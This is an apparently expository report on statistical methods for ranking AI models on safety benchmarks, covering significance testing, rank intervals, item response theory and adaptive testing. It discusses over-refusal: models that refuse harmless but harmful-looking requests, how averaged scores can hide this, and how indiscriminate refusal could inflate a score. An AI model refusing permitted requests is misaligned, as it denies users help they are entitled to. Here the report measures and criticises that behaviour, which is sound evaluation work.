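*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second. If A and B each always respond the same way to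 a given prompt, A is certainly safer on these 500 items, and p = 0.12 reflects uncertainty about other items of the same kind.

The report also fits regression models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, estimating each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. The regressions often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions.

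A ranking becomes less certain when it is meant to apply to a wider population. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, reanalysed 15 models' results on MMLU, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. When they treated all 570,000 marks for each model as separate observations, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the models' possible ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth from the top. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to claim that one model is safer across kinds of harm that the suite doesn't cover should use the number of kinds of harm in the suite as the sample size, not the number of prompts.

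A statistically significant difference may also be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing an indifference margin, such as two percentage points on MMLU, and testing whether the gap exceeds it. For a severe harm, even a gap of 0.1 percentage points might matter.

### Comparing many models at once

Twenty models make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally safe and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Here a pair would count as different only if its p-value were below 0.05/190, or about 0.00026.

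This makes differences much harder to detect. In a two-sided exact test of one pair, six disagreements are enough for significance if all are in the same direction, but with 190 pairs it takes 13. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 12,000 separate items per model, up from 4,670. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and detects at least as many differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

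Planning only a few comparisons preserves more statistical power after correction for multiple testing. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested how three versions of an agent's instructions affected six models' attempts to use tools in forbidden ways. The study had only 18 planned comparisons, and 16 were still significant after a Bonferroni correction. The effects were also large. The rate of safe tool use varied by 21 to 57 percentage points across the three versions, depending on the model.

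An evaluator can report a range of plausible ranks for each model instead of a single rank. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, test each model against all the others in both directions and apply Holm's correction. With rank 1 as the safest, a model's best plausible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly safer. Its worst plausible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly less safe. If four of the other 19 models are significantly safer and nine are significantly less safe, the range is 5 to 11.

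Correcting for the 19 comparisons that involve one model is enough only if the evaluator chose that model in advance, rather than picking the leader after seeing the ranking. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a range for a single model and a wider one that covers every model at once. Checking the ranking repeatedly as results arrive further raises the risk of being misled by chance, and *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops intervals for that case.

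The bootstrap can also produce rank intervals. It repeatedly draws random samples from the existing items, with replacement, and ranks the models on each sample. It can fail badly when models are tied. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their method.

### Lucky leaders and tiers

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the problem with ties by drawing fewer items than the original test had. The paper applies this method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks that each model passes or fails. Two of the 173 models tied for first, each passing 79.2% of the tasks. These two came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the resampled rankings, and the third model came first in 26.4%. Both leaders had an 80% rank interval of 1 to 6.

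The leaders' scores were probably also too high. Every score depends partly on luck, and the models with the highest scores are more likely to have been lucky, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimate that it added 0.9 percentage points to the leading score. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

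The effect can be proportionally much larger when failures are rare. Suppose 20 models all have a true failure rate of 1%, their failures are independent, and each answers 500 items. The model with the fewest failures will have 1.4 on average, an observed rate of 0.28%. An evaluator who wants to know how safe the winner is should therefore test it again on new items.

Xu and colleagues also group models into tiers. They start with the leader's rank interval and add the next model if all the intervals in the tier would still share at least one rank. Otherwise, that model starts a new tier. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 models were in the top tier.

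Tiers reflect uncertainty in the ranking better than a strict order does, but their boundaries are partly arbitrary. Suppose three models have rank intervals of 1–3, 2–5 and 4–7. The first two overlap at ranks 2 and 3, so they form a tier, and the third starts another. But the second and third also overlap, at ranks 4 and 5. A rule that allows only top-tier models to be released would allow the second model and block the third without good evidence that they differ.

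*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gives some support for tiers in safety testing. It ranked six models using 12 versions of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models almost never changed places with others, and most reversals were among the middle four.

### Ranking models by head-to-head results

The Bradley–Terry model turns paired results into a ranking by treating each item as a match. It gives every model a strength w, and the probability that model i beats model j is

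w<sub>i</sub> / (w<sub>i</sub> + w<sub>j</sub>)

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) points out that multiplying every strength by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the ratios between strengths matter. On a pass-fail test, a model wins an item if it passes and its opponent fails. The basic Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties, but most items in a safety suite are ties because both models pass.

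Evaluators can leave the ties out or count each one as half a win for both models. The second method is common in chatbot rankings, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). If evaluators leave out the 497 ties between A and B, A wins 3–0 and the best-fitting strength ratio is infinite. If they count the ties as half-wins, A wins 251.5 to 248.5 and the models look almost equal.

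For a less extreme example, suppose one model fails 1% of 1,000 items, another fails 10%, and their failures are unrelated. On average, the safer model wins 99 items, the other wins 9, and they tie on 892. Leaving out the ties gives a strength ratio of 11 to 1, which is also the ratio of the models' odds of failing. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives 545 to 455, or 1.2 to 1. If someone adds 9,000 easy items that both models pass, the ratio without ties stays at 11, but the ratio with half-wins falls to 1.02. A rating based on half-wins therefore depends heavily on how many easy items the suite contains.

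Extensions by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson give ties their own probability, which is highest when two models are equally strong. This suits sports but can mislead in a safety suite. The two models in the example tie on 89% of items even though one fails ten times as often. *Polyrating* (2024) found that the Davidson and Bradley–Terry models performed almost identically on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. Pass-fail suites usually have a much larger share of ties, so this result may not apply to them.

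When every model has answered every item, Bradley–Terry with half-wins gives the same order as the pass rate, because each extra pass earns a model half a point against every opponent. The method is more useful when models have answered different items, since it can compare two models through shared opponents.

### Whether a ranking would repeat

A ranking is reliable if a new set of similar items would put the models in roughly the same order. Split-half reliability estimates this from a single test. The evaluator splits the items in half, scores every model on each half, and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of scores. Because each half is shorter than the full test, the evaluator then uses the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the full test's reliability.

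Reliability depends on both the number of items and how much the models differ. Suppose the models' true failure rates are spread evenly between 0.5% and 1.5%. The variance between models is then about 0.0000083, while the chance variance in each model's observed rate on 500 items is about 0.00002. The reliability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, or about 0.3. Raising it to 0.8 would take about 4,750 items.

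Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* by running ten tests of gender bias on ten leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks included choosing between equally qualified job candidates and writing a description of a person. Most tests gave each item a bias score instead of a pass or fail. Eight of the ten tests detected bias.

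None of the tests ranked the models reliably. The best two, WinoBias and a hiring test, had split-half reliabilities of 0.57 and 0.56, and most of the others were near zero or negative. Each test had only 12 to 40 items, so even these estimates are very uncertain. The models were also similar, with differences between them accounting for at most 12% of the variance in scores on any test. The rest came from differences between items. Under these conditions, a test can show that the average score is above zero, but it can't reliably show which model's score is highest.

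The rankings from different tests didn't agree either. Kendall's W measures agreement between several rankings, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was 0.07 for the eight tests that could be compared, no better than chance (p = 0.83). Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between job candidates, so this comparison covered only nine models and could have missed weak agreement.

Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models to find out whether the original ones were too similar. The reliability of one test, which analyses descriptions of people, rose from 0.39 to 0.71. Agreement between tests stayed at chance level, even among the six weaker models alone, which suggests that the tests measure different things. Models tended to favour women when they had to choose between candidates, but to follow male stereotypes in free writing. The evidence is incomplete because the two most reliable tests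 weren't run on the weaker models, and the researchers rebuilt all ten tests instead of using the original code.

Longer tests would help with reliability but not with agreement. The general Spearman–Brown formula says that raising reliability from r to a target t requires multiplying the number of items by

t(1 − r) / [r(1 − t)]

Guey and colleagues estimate that, to reach a target of 0.8, the hiring test would need about 38 items instead of 12, the test based on descriptions about 248 instead of 40, and a third test about 1,000 instead of 32. More items would make each test's ranking more stable, but the stable rankings would still disagree if the tests measure different things.

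Safety tests for agents show similar disagreement. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four suites and found no evidence that the rankings agreed (W = 0.10, p = 0.94). A small group of models can also show a pattern by chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), seven models seemed to show a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would have a correlation at least as strong as −0.64, in either direction, about one time in seven.

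## Estimating safety from which items a model passes

A pass rate gives every item the same weight, so it can't distinguish between models X and Y in the first section, which each passed four of six items but failed different ones. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, also uses the pattern of passes, so two candidates with the same number of correct answers can get different scores. IRT gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination, and each model an ability. On a safety test, "ability" means a tendency to respond safely, not a skill.

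### The two-parameter model

The formula starts from the gap between a model's ability, θ, and an item's difficulty, b. When the two are equal, the model passes half the time. Multiplying the gap by the item's discrimination, a, gives the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), turns these log-odds into a probability:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

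Statisticians call this the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, because each item has two parameters.

| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if a = 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| Chance of passing if a = 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

An item with a discrimination of 2 separates stronger from weaker models fairly well, but one with a discrimination of 0.5 hardly does, since a model two units below the item's difficulty still passes about a quarter of the time.

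The formula assumes that a single number, its ability, describes each model. It also assumes that, for a model of known ability, passing one item gives no further information about passing another. Families of reworded prompts break the second assumption.

### Two models with eight passes each

Suppose an evaluator already knows every a and b and wants to estimate one model's ability from its marks. Let x<sub>j</sub> be 1 if the model passes item j and 0 if it fails. A passed item adds log P<sub>j</sub> to the log-probability of the marks, and a failed item adds log(1 − P<sub>j</sub>). The difference between these two terms is the log-odds, a<sub>j</sub>(θ − b<sub>j</sub>), so the total is

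Σ a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>(θ − b<sub>j</sub>) + Σ log(1 − P<sub>j</sub>)

The marks affect the estimate of θ only through Σ a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>, the sum of the discriminations of the items that the model passed. Spagliardi and colleagues also assume beforehand that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, which pulls each estimate towards zero. The most probable ability is then the value of θ that satisfies

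θ + Σ a<sub>j</sub>P<sub>j</sub>(θ) = Σ a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

A hypothetical suite has ten items, all with a difficulty of 0. Five are sharp, with a discrimination of 2, and five are blunt, with a discrimination of 0.5.

| | Sharp items passed | Blunt items passed | Pass rate | Weighted total | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 8/10 | 11.5 | 1.04 |
| Model H | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8/10 | 8.5 | 0.37 |

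G gets the higher ability estimate because both its failures were on blunt items, which weaker and stronger models fail almost equally often. The evidence that G is better is weak, because with only ten items the gap of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.69.

In the 2PL, when every model answers the same items and two items have the same discrimination, failing the easy one lowers a model's estimated ability exactly as much as failing the hard one. Difficulty affects the comparison only when models have answered different items, although people often describe IRT as giving more credit for hard items.

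### Whether a higher ability means a safer model

G and H failed equally often, so the claim that G is safer needs explaining. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, warn that IRT changes what a score means. A pass rate is an average over a set of items, while an IRT ability is a hidden quantity defined by a statistical formula. Readers who confuse the two will misinterpret the result.

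This could be serious in safety testing. Suppose G's two failures were on requests for help with a nerve agent, and that models fail such requests for reasons unrelated to how they handle insults or fraud. Those items would then have low discriminations, and failing them would lower G's estimated safety only slightly. IRT weights an item by how closely it follows the scale that the other items share, regardless of how much harm a failure would cause.

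Equal weights are also a choice. Jo and Wilson argue that treating an average as a measure of capability assumes that all questions are equally informative about it. They don't claim that either theory is correct. They recommend that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean and, where possible, check whether their conclusions hold under another theory.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight language tasks. Pass rates and IRT abilities ranked the models in much the same order, but the two scores still differed in meaning. For example, one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower IRT ability on the task with easier questions. Jo and Wilson also tried two methods that estimate separate skills. Estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher when the method allowed for a lack of world knowledge as the cause of poor film recommendations.

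The pass rate is clearly better for certification because, if the items are a fair sample of real requests, it estimates how often the model will fail on real requests, whatever the cause. An estimated ability is more useful for comparing general tendencies, especially between models that were given different tests. If the two measures rank a pair of candidates differently, the evaluator should read the items that cause the disagreement before trusting either measure.

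### Estimating items and abilities together

The equation above gives the abilities if the item parameters are known, and a logistic regression for each item could estimate its difficulty and discrimination if the abilities were known. In practice, an evaluator usually has only the response matrix and must estimate both the abilities and the item parameters from it.

The standard method, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that the models' abilities follow a standard normal distribution. For any trial set of item parameters, it calculates the probability of each model's row of marks, averaged over the abilities the model might have. It then searches for the item parameters that make the whole matrix most probable. The evaluator can then use these parameters to calculate each model's ability.

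The assumed distribution also sets the units. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination would leave all the probabilities unchanged, and so would reversing the signs of all three. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that the method needs constraints to rule out such duplicates. An ability of 1 therefore means roughly one standard deviation above the average model in the pool. Adding weak models to the pool would raise a model's estimated ability, so that estimate alone can't show whether the model meets a limit of 1%. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination also depend on the models tested.

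Small pools of models cause a more serious problem. Suppose an item splits the models perfectly, so that every model above a certain ability passes and every model below it fails. A steeper curve always fits such an item better, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit. With few models, a perfect split can easily happen by chance. If there are six models and their order is already clear, an item whose marks are decided by coin toss has a 5 in 64 chance of splitting them perfectly, so about 31 of 400 such items would look like very good tests of safety.

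A prior that treats extreme discriminations as unlikely can limit the damage. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this by splitting their models into two random halves and fitting the 2PL to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half and checked the same items' discriminations in the second.

| Discrimination retained by the top 25 items | Without priors | With priors |
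|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, the items that looked best on AdvBench lost almost three quarters of their discrimination when tested on new models, another case of the winner's curse. Priors reduce this loss by making the first estimates less extreme, so the higher percentages retained with priors don't necessarily mean that the method chose better items.

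It may be safer still to give every item the same discrimination. When every model has a result on every item, this version of IRT ranks models exactly as their pass rates do, because the weighted total is the number of passes multiplied by a constant. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject it because their estimated discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark, and a likelihood-ratio test favoured separate discriminations on all eight benchmarks. But the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured equal discriminations on seven of them.

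Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They hid a fifth of 81 models' results on HarmBench, fitted IRT to the rest and used it to predict the hidden results. When all items had the same discrimination, the predictions gave the true result a probability of about 72%, as a geometric mean. When each item had its own discrimination, the figure fell to 63%. The more flexible formula seems to have fitted chance patterns in the results that were not hidden.

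As a rough guide, simulations in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) suggest that accurate estimates from pass-fail marks require at least 64 models when items have equal discriminations, and about 128 when discriminations vary. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 to 82 models per benchmark. In the same simulations, as few as two models were enough when nearly exact pass probabilities replaced single marks. But measuring a 50% pass probability that precisely, with a standard error of one percentage point, would take 2,500 runs of each item.

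### When IRT changes a ranking

With complete data, IRT seldom changes a ranking much. Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 between IRT abilities and pass rates on six safety benchmarks. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because two models can change places only if each fails an item the other passes. Candidate A passed all 500 of its items and candidate B passed 497, so no set of positive weights could put B ahead. Differences in weight also tend to even out over hundreds of items.

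Spagliardi and colleagues argue that IRT still helps when pass rates are close to 100%. On the 1,000 prompts in Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95% of the time, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. In one example, a model with 43 failures (a 95.7% pass rate) and a model with one failure (99.9%) differed by nearly five units of ability. The failure counts alone already separate these two models clearly. Converting their pass rates to log-odds gives 3.1 and 6.9, so much of the extra spread comes from the logistic scale, which stretches small differences near 100% without adding evidence about them.

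IRT can make a large difference when models have answered different items. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example with two systems. The better one has an ability of 2 and takes only items with a difficulty of 1. The other has an ability of −0.5 and takes only items with a difficulty of −1.5. Each system's ability is one unit above the difficulty of its items, so with a discrimination of 1 both pass 73% of the time and would look equal by average score. IRT can correct for this if other systems have taken both sets of items, because their results show that one set is harder.

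Kang then simulated ten systems and ten items, varying the amount of missing data and the spread of difficulty. The table shows the lowest rank correlations with the true order.

| Which results were missing | Ranking by average | Ranking by IRT |
|---|---|---|
| Depended on difficulty | 0.24 | 0.993 |
| Chosen at random | 0.77 | not stated |

The 0.24 figure came from the most extreme case, with 70% of results missing and a difficulty range of five units. Averages did much better when results were missing at random, and with no missing results their correlation with the true order was above 0.95. Missing data is therefore most misleading when the items a system was tested on are unusually easy or hard. A ranking compiled from developers' own safety reports could have this problem if developers choose which test suites to publish.

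These simulations favour IRT because Kang generated all the marks from the 2PL formula. They also used at least 100 trials for each combination of system and item, so chance had little effect. Real suites usually have one mark per item, and no formula fits their marks exactly.

When a developer runs only part of a suite, the average score depends on how difficult the chosen items are. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* trains a model to predict each question's difficulty from its text, since estimating difficulty from many models' answers is expensive.

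Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested IRT in less favorable settings. They simulated response matrices under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, and compared four ways of estimating the parameters. The classical methods were sometimes infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but they gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed.

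Both conditions are common in safety testing, where evaluators may have only a few dozen models, and those models often come in families from the same developer or cluster near a perfect score. The choice of software adds to the uncertainty. Qu and colleagues found that one popular IRT package, mirt, failed to converge on four of six large benchmarks. In their simulations, another package, py-irt, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives. Spagliardi and colleagues and Stewart and colleagues both used py-irt. Qu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their results are a good reason to repeat an IRT ranking with a second package.

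Some tools also rank models by ability without showing how uncertain the rankings are, a weakness they share with leaderboards that list only pass rates. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, notes that a recent neural-network method for IRT gave a single value for each ability, with no margin of error, and adds a way to calculate one.

### Whether safety is one scale

Even perfect estimates couldn't place X and Y properly on one scale, because X fails only in role-play and Y only on direct requests. A multidimensional version of IRT gives each model several abilities. With two, the log-odds of passing an item are

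a<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> + d

where d measures how easy the item is. If θ<sub>1</sub> is resistance to direct requests and θ<sub>2</sub> is resistance to role-play, X is high on the first and low on the second, and Y is the reverse.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items to find out how many scales real safety tests need. They estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, using the 134 models with complete results. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why some abilities rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

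| Factor | Benchmarks | How the study scored the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searching for set phrases |

Strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. Results on two safety tests can even be negatively correlated. Models' abilities on AHB, which tests refusal of harmful requests, had a correlation of −0.56 with their abilities on TruthfulQA.

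The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker than the evidence for more than one. Some statistical criteria favoured two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the firm conclusion. The factors also match the scoring methods in the last column, so the division may partly reflect differences between judges. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, so it is surprising that it is grouped with a set of health questions rather than with HarmBench.

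A single benchmark can measure several abilities. Stewart and colleagues chose HarmBench because models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three similar datasets, which left little to analyse. They compared formulas that give each model one ability with a formula that gives it three, for direct requests, requests with added context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The best single-ability formula gave held-out pass-fail results a typical probability of 72%, and the three-ability formula gave them 77%. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with the other two at only 0.45 and 0.60.

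Copyright items probably differ from the others because a model can reproduce a song lyric only if it memorised it in training. A model that doesn't know the words may pass without refusing. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, using two abilities still gave better predictions than using one, but only by about one percentage point.

Mixing these behaviours can distort comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by their overall HarmBench ability and found 13 items that one company's models still passed more often. When they matched the models separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained. This suggests that most of the 13 reflected different strengths across the three kinds of request, although matching on separate abilities may also have hidden some real differences between the companies. The comparison included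 only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

Scores on some tests labelled as safety tests mostly track an ability other than safety. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, applied multidimensional IRT to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions. Ten of the 16 benchmarks were safety tests and six were reasoning tests, but the method did not use these labels. It found two main scales, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. The table shows how some benchmark scores correlate with each scale. The direction of each scale is arbitrary, so the safety column reverses Ai2's signs to make higher values on the safety scale mean safer.

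| Benchmark | Correlation with safety | Correlation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| XSTest | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| BBQ, a test of social stereotypes | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| WMDP | −0.21 | −0.89 |

A model can do badly on BBQ because it loses track of who did what in a story. WMDP has the opposite problem, because a model passes an item by not knowing the answer. If a developer improves a model's reasoning and changes nothing else, its BBQ score will tend to rise and its WMDP score to fall. The average of the two might barely change, and neither change would show whether the model had become more willing to help people cause harm.

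The scales such an analysis finds depend on the tests included. Ai2 found a reasoning scale partly because it included six reasoning benchmarks. The models it analysed all date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. BenchMIRT predicted 79% of individual marks correctly, compared with 70% for the benchmark average, but the plain average was slightly better at ranking models on randomly chosen hidden items. Multidimensional IRT is therefore more useful for checking what a suite measures than for replacing its pass rates.

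### How an average hides over-refusal

The clearest conflict is between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlated negatively with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (between −0.67 and −0.77), so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

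This pattern comes from 134 models, so it is much less likely to be due to chance than the pattern among the seven agent models in the previous section, even though many of the 134 belong to the same families.

An average can hide the conflict completely, as in this invented example.

| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 95% | 93% | 40% | 76% |
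| Permissive model | 75% | 73% | 80% | 76% |

The cautious model refuses 60% of the harmless requests, and the permissive one helps with about a quarter of the harmful ones, so hardly any buyer would consider them interchangeable.

A model can also raise its average by refusing indiscriminately, because two of the three benchmarks measure nearly the same behaviour. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89. If the permissive model's developer made it refuse more requests of every kind, it might gain ten points on each of these benchmarks and lose ten on OR-Bench-Hard, which would raise its average by 3.3 points. With one test of harmful requests and two of harmless ones, the same change would lower the average by 3.3 points.

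Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much the three benchmarks cancel each other out. The average correlation between pairs of abilities was −0.18. They then reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that a higher score meant more refusals on all three, which made the combined score a measure of strictness rather than safety. The average correlation rose to 0.78, and the combined score became easier to estimate. A 25-item test reproduced the models' order on it with a rank correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79.

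Some models can do better than others on both sides of this trade-off, because a correlation of −0.7 accounts for only about half of the variance in over-refusal. In Ai2's results on WildJailbreak, another suite that mixes jailbreaks with harmless requests, models' performance on the harmless requests followed general reasoning more than safety. This suggests that better reasoning may help a model recognise harmless requests and answer more of them without becoming more permissive about the rest.

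Evaluators should therefore report the two pass rates separately. If one model is better on both, it ranks higher under any positive weights. If each model is better on one rate, as in the table, the order depends on how the evaluator weighs a harmful answer against a needless refusal. That weight can't be derived from the response matrix.

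## Choosing which test items to run

Most items in a safety suite do little to rank models, because nearly every model passes them. An evaluator who knows each item's difficulty and discrimination can run far fewer items and get almost the same ranking. But the best items for ranking models are often unsuitable for certifying a model or catching a rare, serious failure.

### How much one item reveals

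Fisher information measures how precisely a mark on one item can locate a model's ability. It is the squared slope of the item's curve (how fast the chance of passing rises with ability) divided by the variance of the mark. In the two-parameter model, the slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing, so the information is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

A model with an ability of 0 passes an item with a = 2 and b = 0 half the time, so the item's information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0. The same model passes an item with a = 1 and b = −3 about 95% of the time, so that item's information is 1 × 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.045. For this model, one item of the first type therefore gives about as much information as 22 of the second.

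The same item can be very informative about one model and useless for another.

| Model's ability | Sharp item (a = 2, b = 0) | Blunt item (a = 0.5, b = 0) | Easy item (a = 1, b = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.002 |

Information adds up across items. With a standard normal prior, the standard error of an estimated ability is about 1/√(1 + total information). For a model with ability 0, 100 easy items give a standard error of 0.43, and five sharp items give a slightly smaller one. For a model with ability 3, the 100 easy items only reduce the standard error from 1 to 0.90.

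### Saturated suites

A suite is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page lists that suite of 100 blunt requests as saturated. Anthropic Red Team is close to saturation, with 67 of 77 models passing more than 95% of its items, yet Spagliardi and colleagues' ability estimates for those 67 models range from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the logistic scale, but the prior also affects the estimates at the top.

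A perfect record has no finite maximum-likelihood ability, because a higher ability always makes a run of passes more probable. *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* mentions a convention that assigns such a record the natural logarithm of twice the number of items, which is 5.3 for 100 items and 7.6 for 1,000. The assigned ability therefore depends only on the length of the test.

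With a prior, the estimate is always finite, but for a perfect record it depends heavily on the prior. The table shows this for an invented suite of 1,000 items, all with a = 1 and b = −3.

| Failures in 1,000 items | Ability with no prior | Prior with a standard deviation of 1 | Prior with a standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 3.91 | 2.62 | 3.30 |
| 0 | No finite value | 2.86 | 3.93 |

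The prior hardly affects the estimate for the model with 43 failures, because the marks determine it, but for a model with no failures, doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the estimate by more than one unit. The model with 43 failures is well below the other two in all three columns, though the size of the gap varies.

The same is probably true of the two real models in the previous section, one with 43 failures and the other with one. Their order is clear, but the gap of nearly five units between them is much less certain. Spagliardi and colleagues call these "standard units", but at least 87% of models were above 1.19, compared with the roughly 12% expected if abilities followed the standard normal prior.

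The prior pulls high abilities towards zero, so it reduces the spread. The highest values come from extending the fitted curves into a region where models almost never fail. At an ability of 6.06, a model would fail one of the invented items about once in 8,600 attempts, a rate too low to check with a test of 1,000 items.

### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each item using the model's results so far. Spagliardi and colleagues start with an estimated ability of 0, run the item with the most information at that ability, record a pass or a fail and update the estimate. They repeat these steps until they have run a fixed number of items.

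Suppose the pool contains these four items.

| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Information at 0 | Information at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | already used |
| Hard | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Very easy | 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The test begins with the medium item. If x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, each update changes the estimate by

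[−θ + Σ a(x − P)] / [1 + Σ a²P(1 − P)]

where the sums cover the items run so far. A pass on the medium item gives 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and repeating the calculation from there settles at 0.52. The hard item is now the most informative. A pass on it would raise the estimate to 1.10, and a fail would lower it to 0.31.

### Fixed short tests

A fixed short test gives every model the same items, so evaluators can choose them once and reuse them. They can build the test one item at a time, each time adding the item that most reduces the total standard error across a set of already tested models. This works better than adding up each item's information across those models and keeping the items with the highest totals, because those items may all be informative about the same group of models and leave the others poorly measured.

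Spagliardi and colleagues compared these methods by ranking ten models that they had not used to choose items or estimate item parameters. They averaged the results over at least 70 random selections of ten models. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the full benchmark at the point where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test had not reached 0.90 when they stopped testing.

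| Benchmark | Items run | Adaptive | Fixed, added one at a time | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
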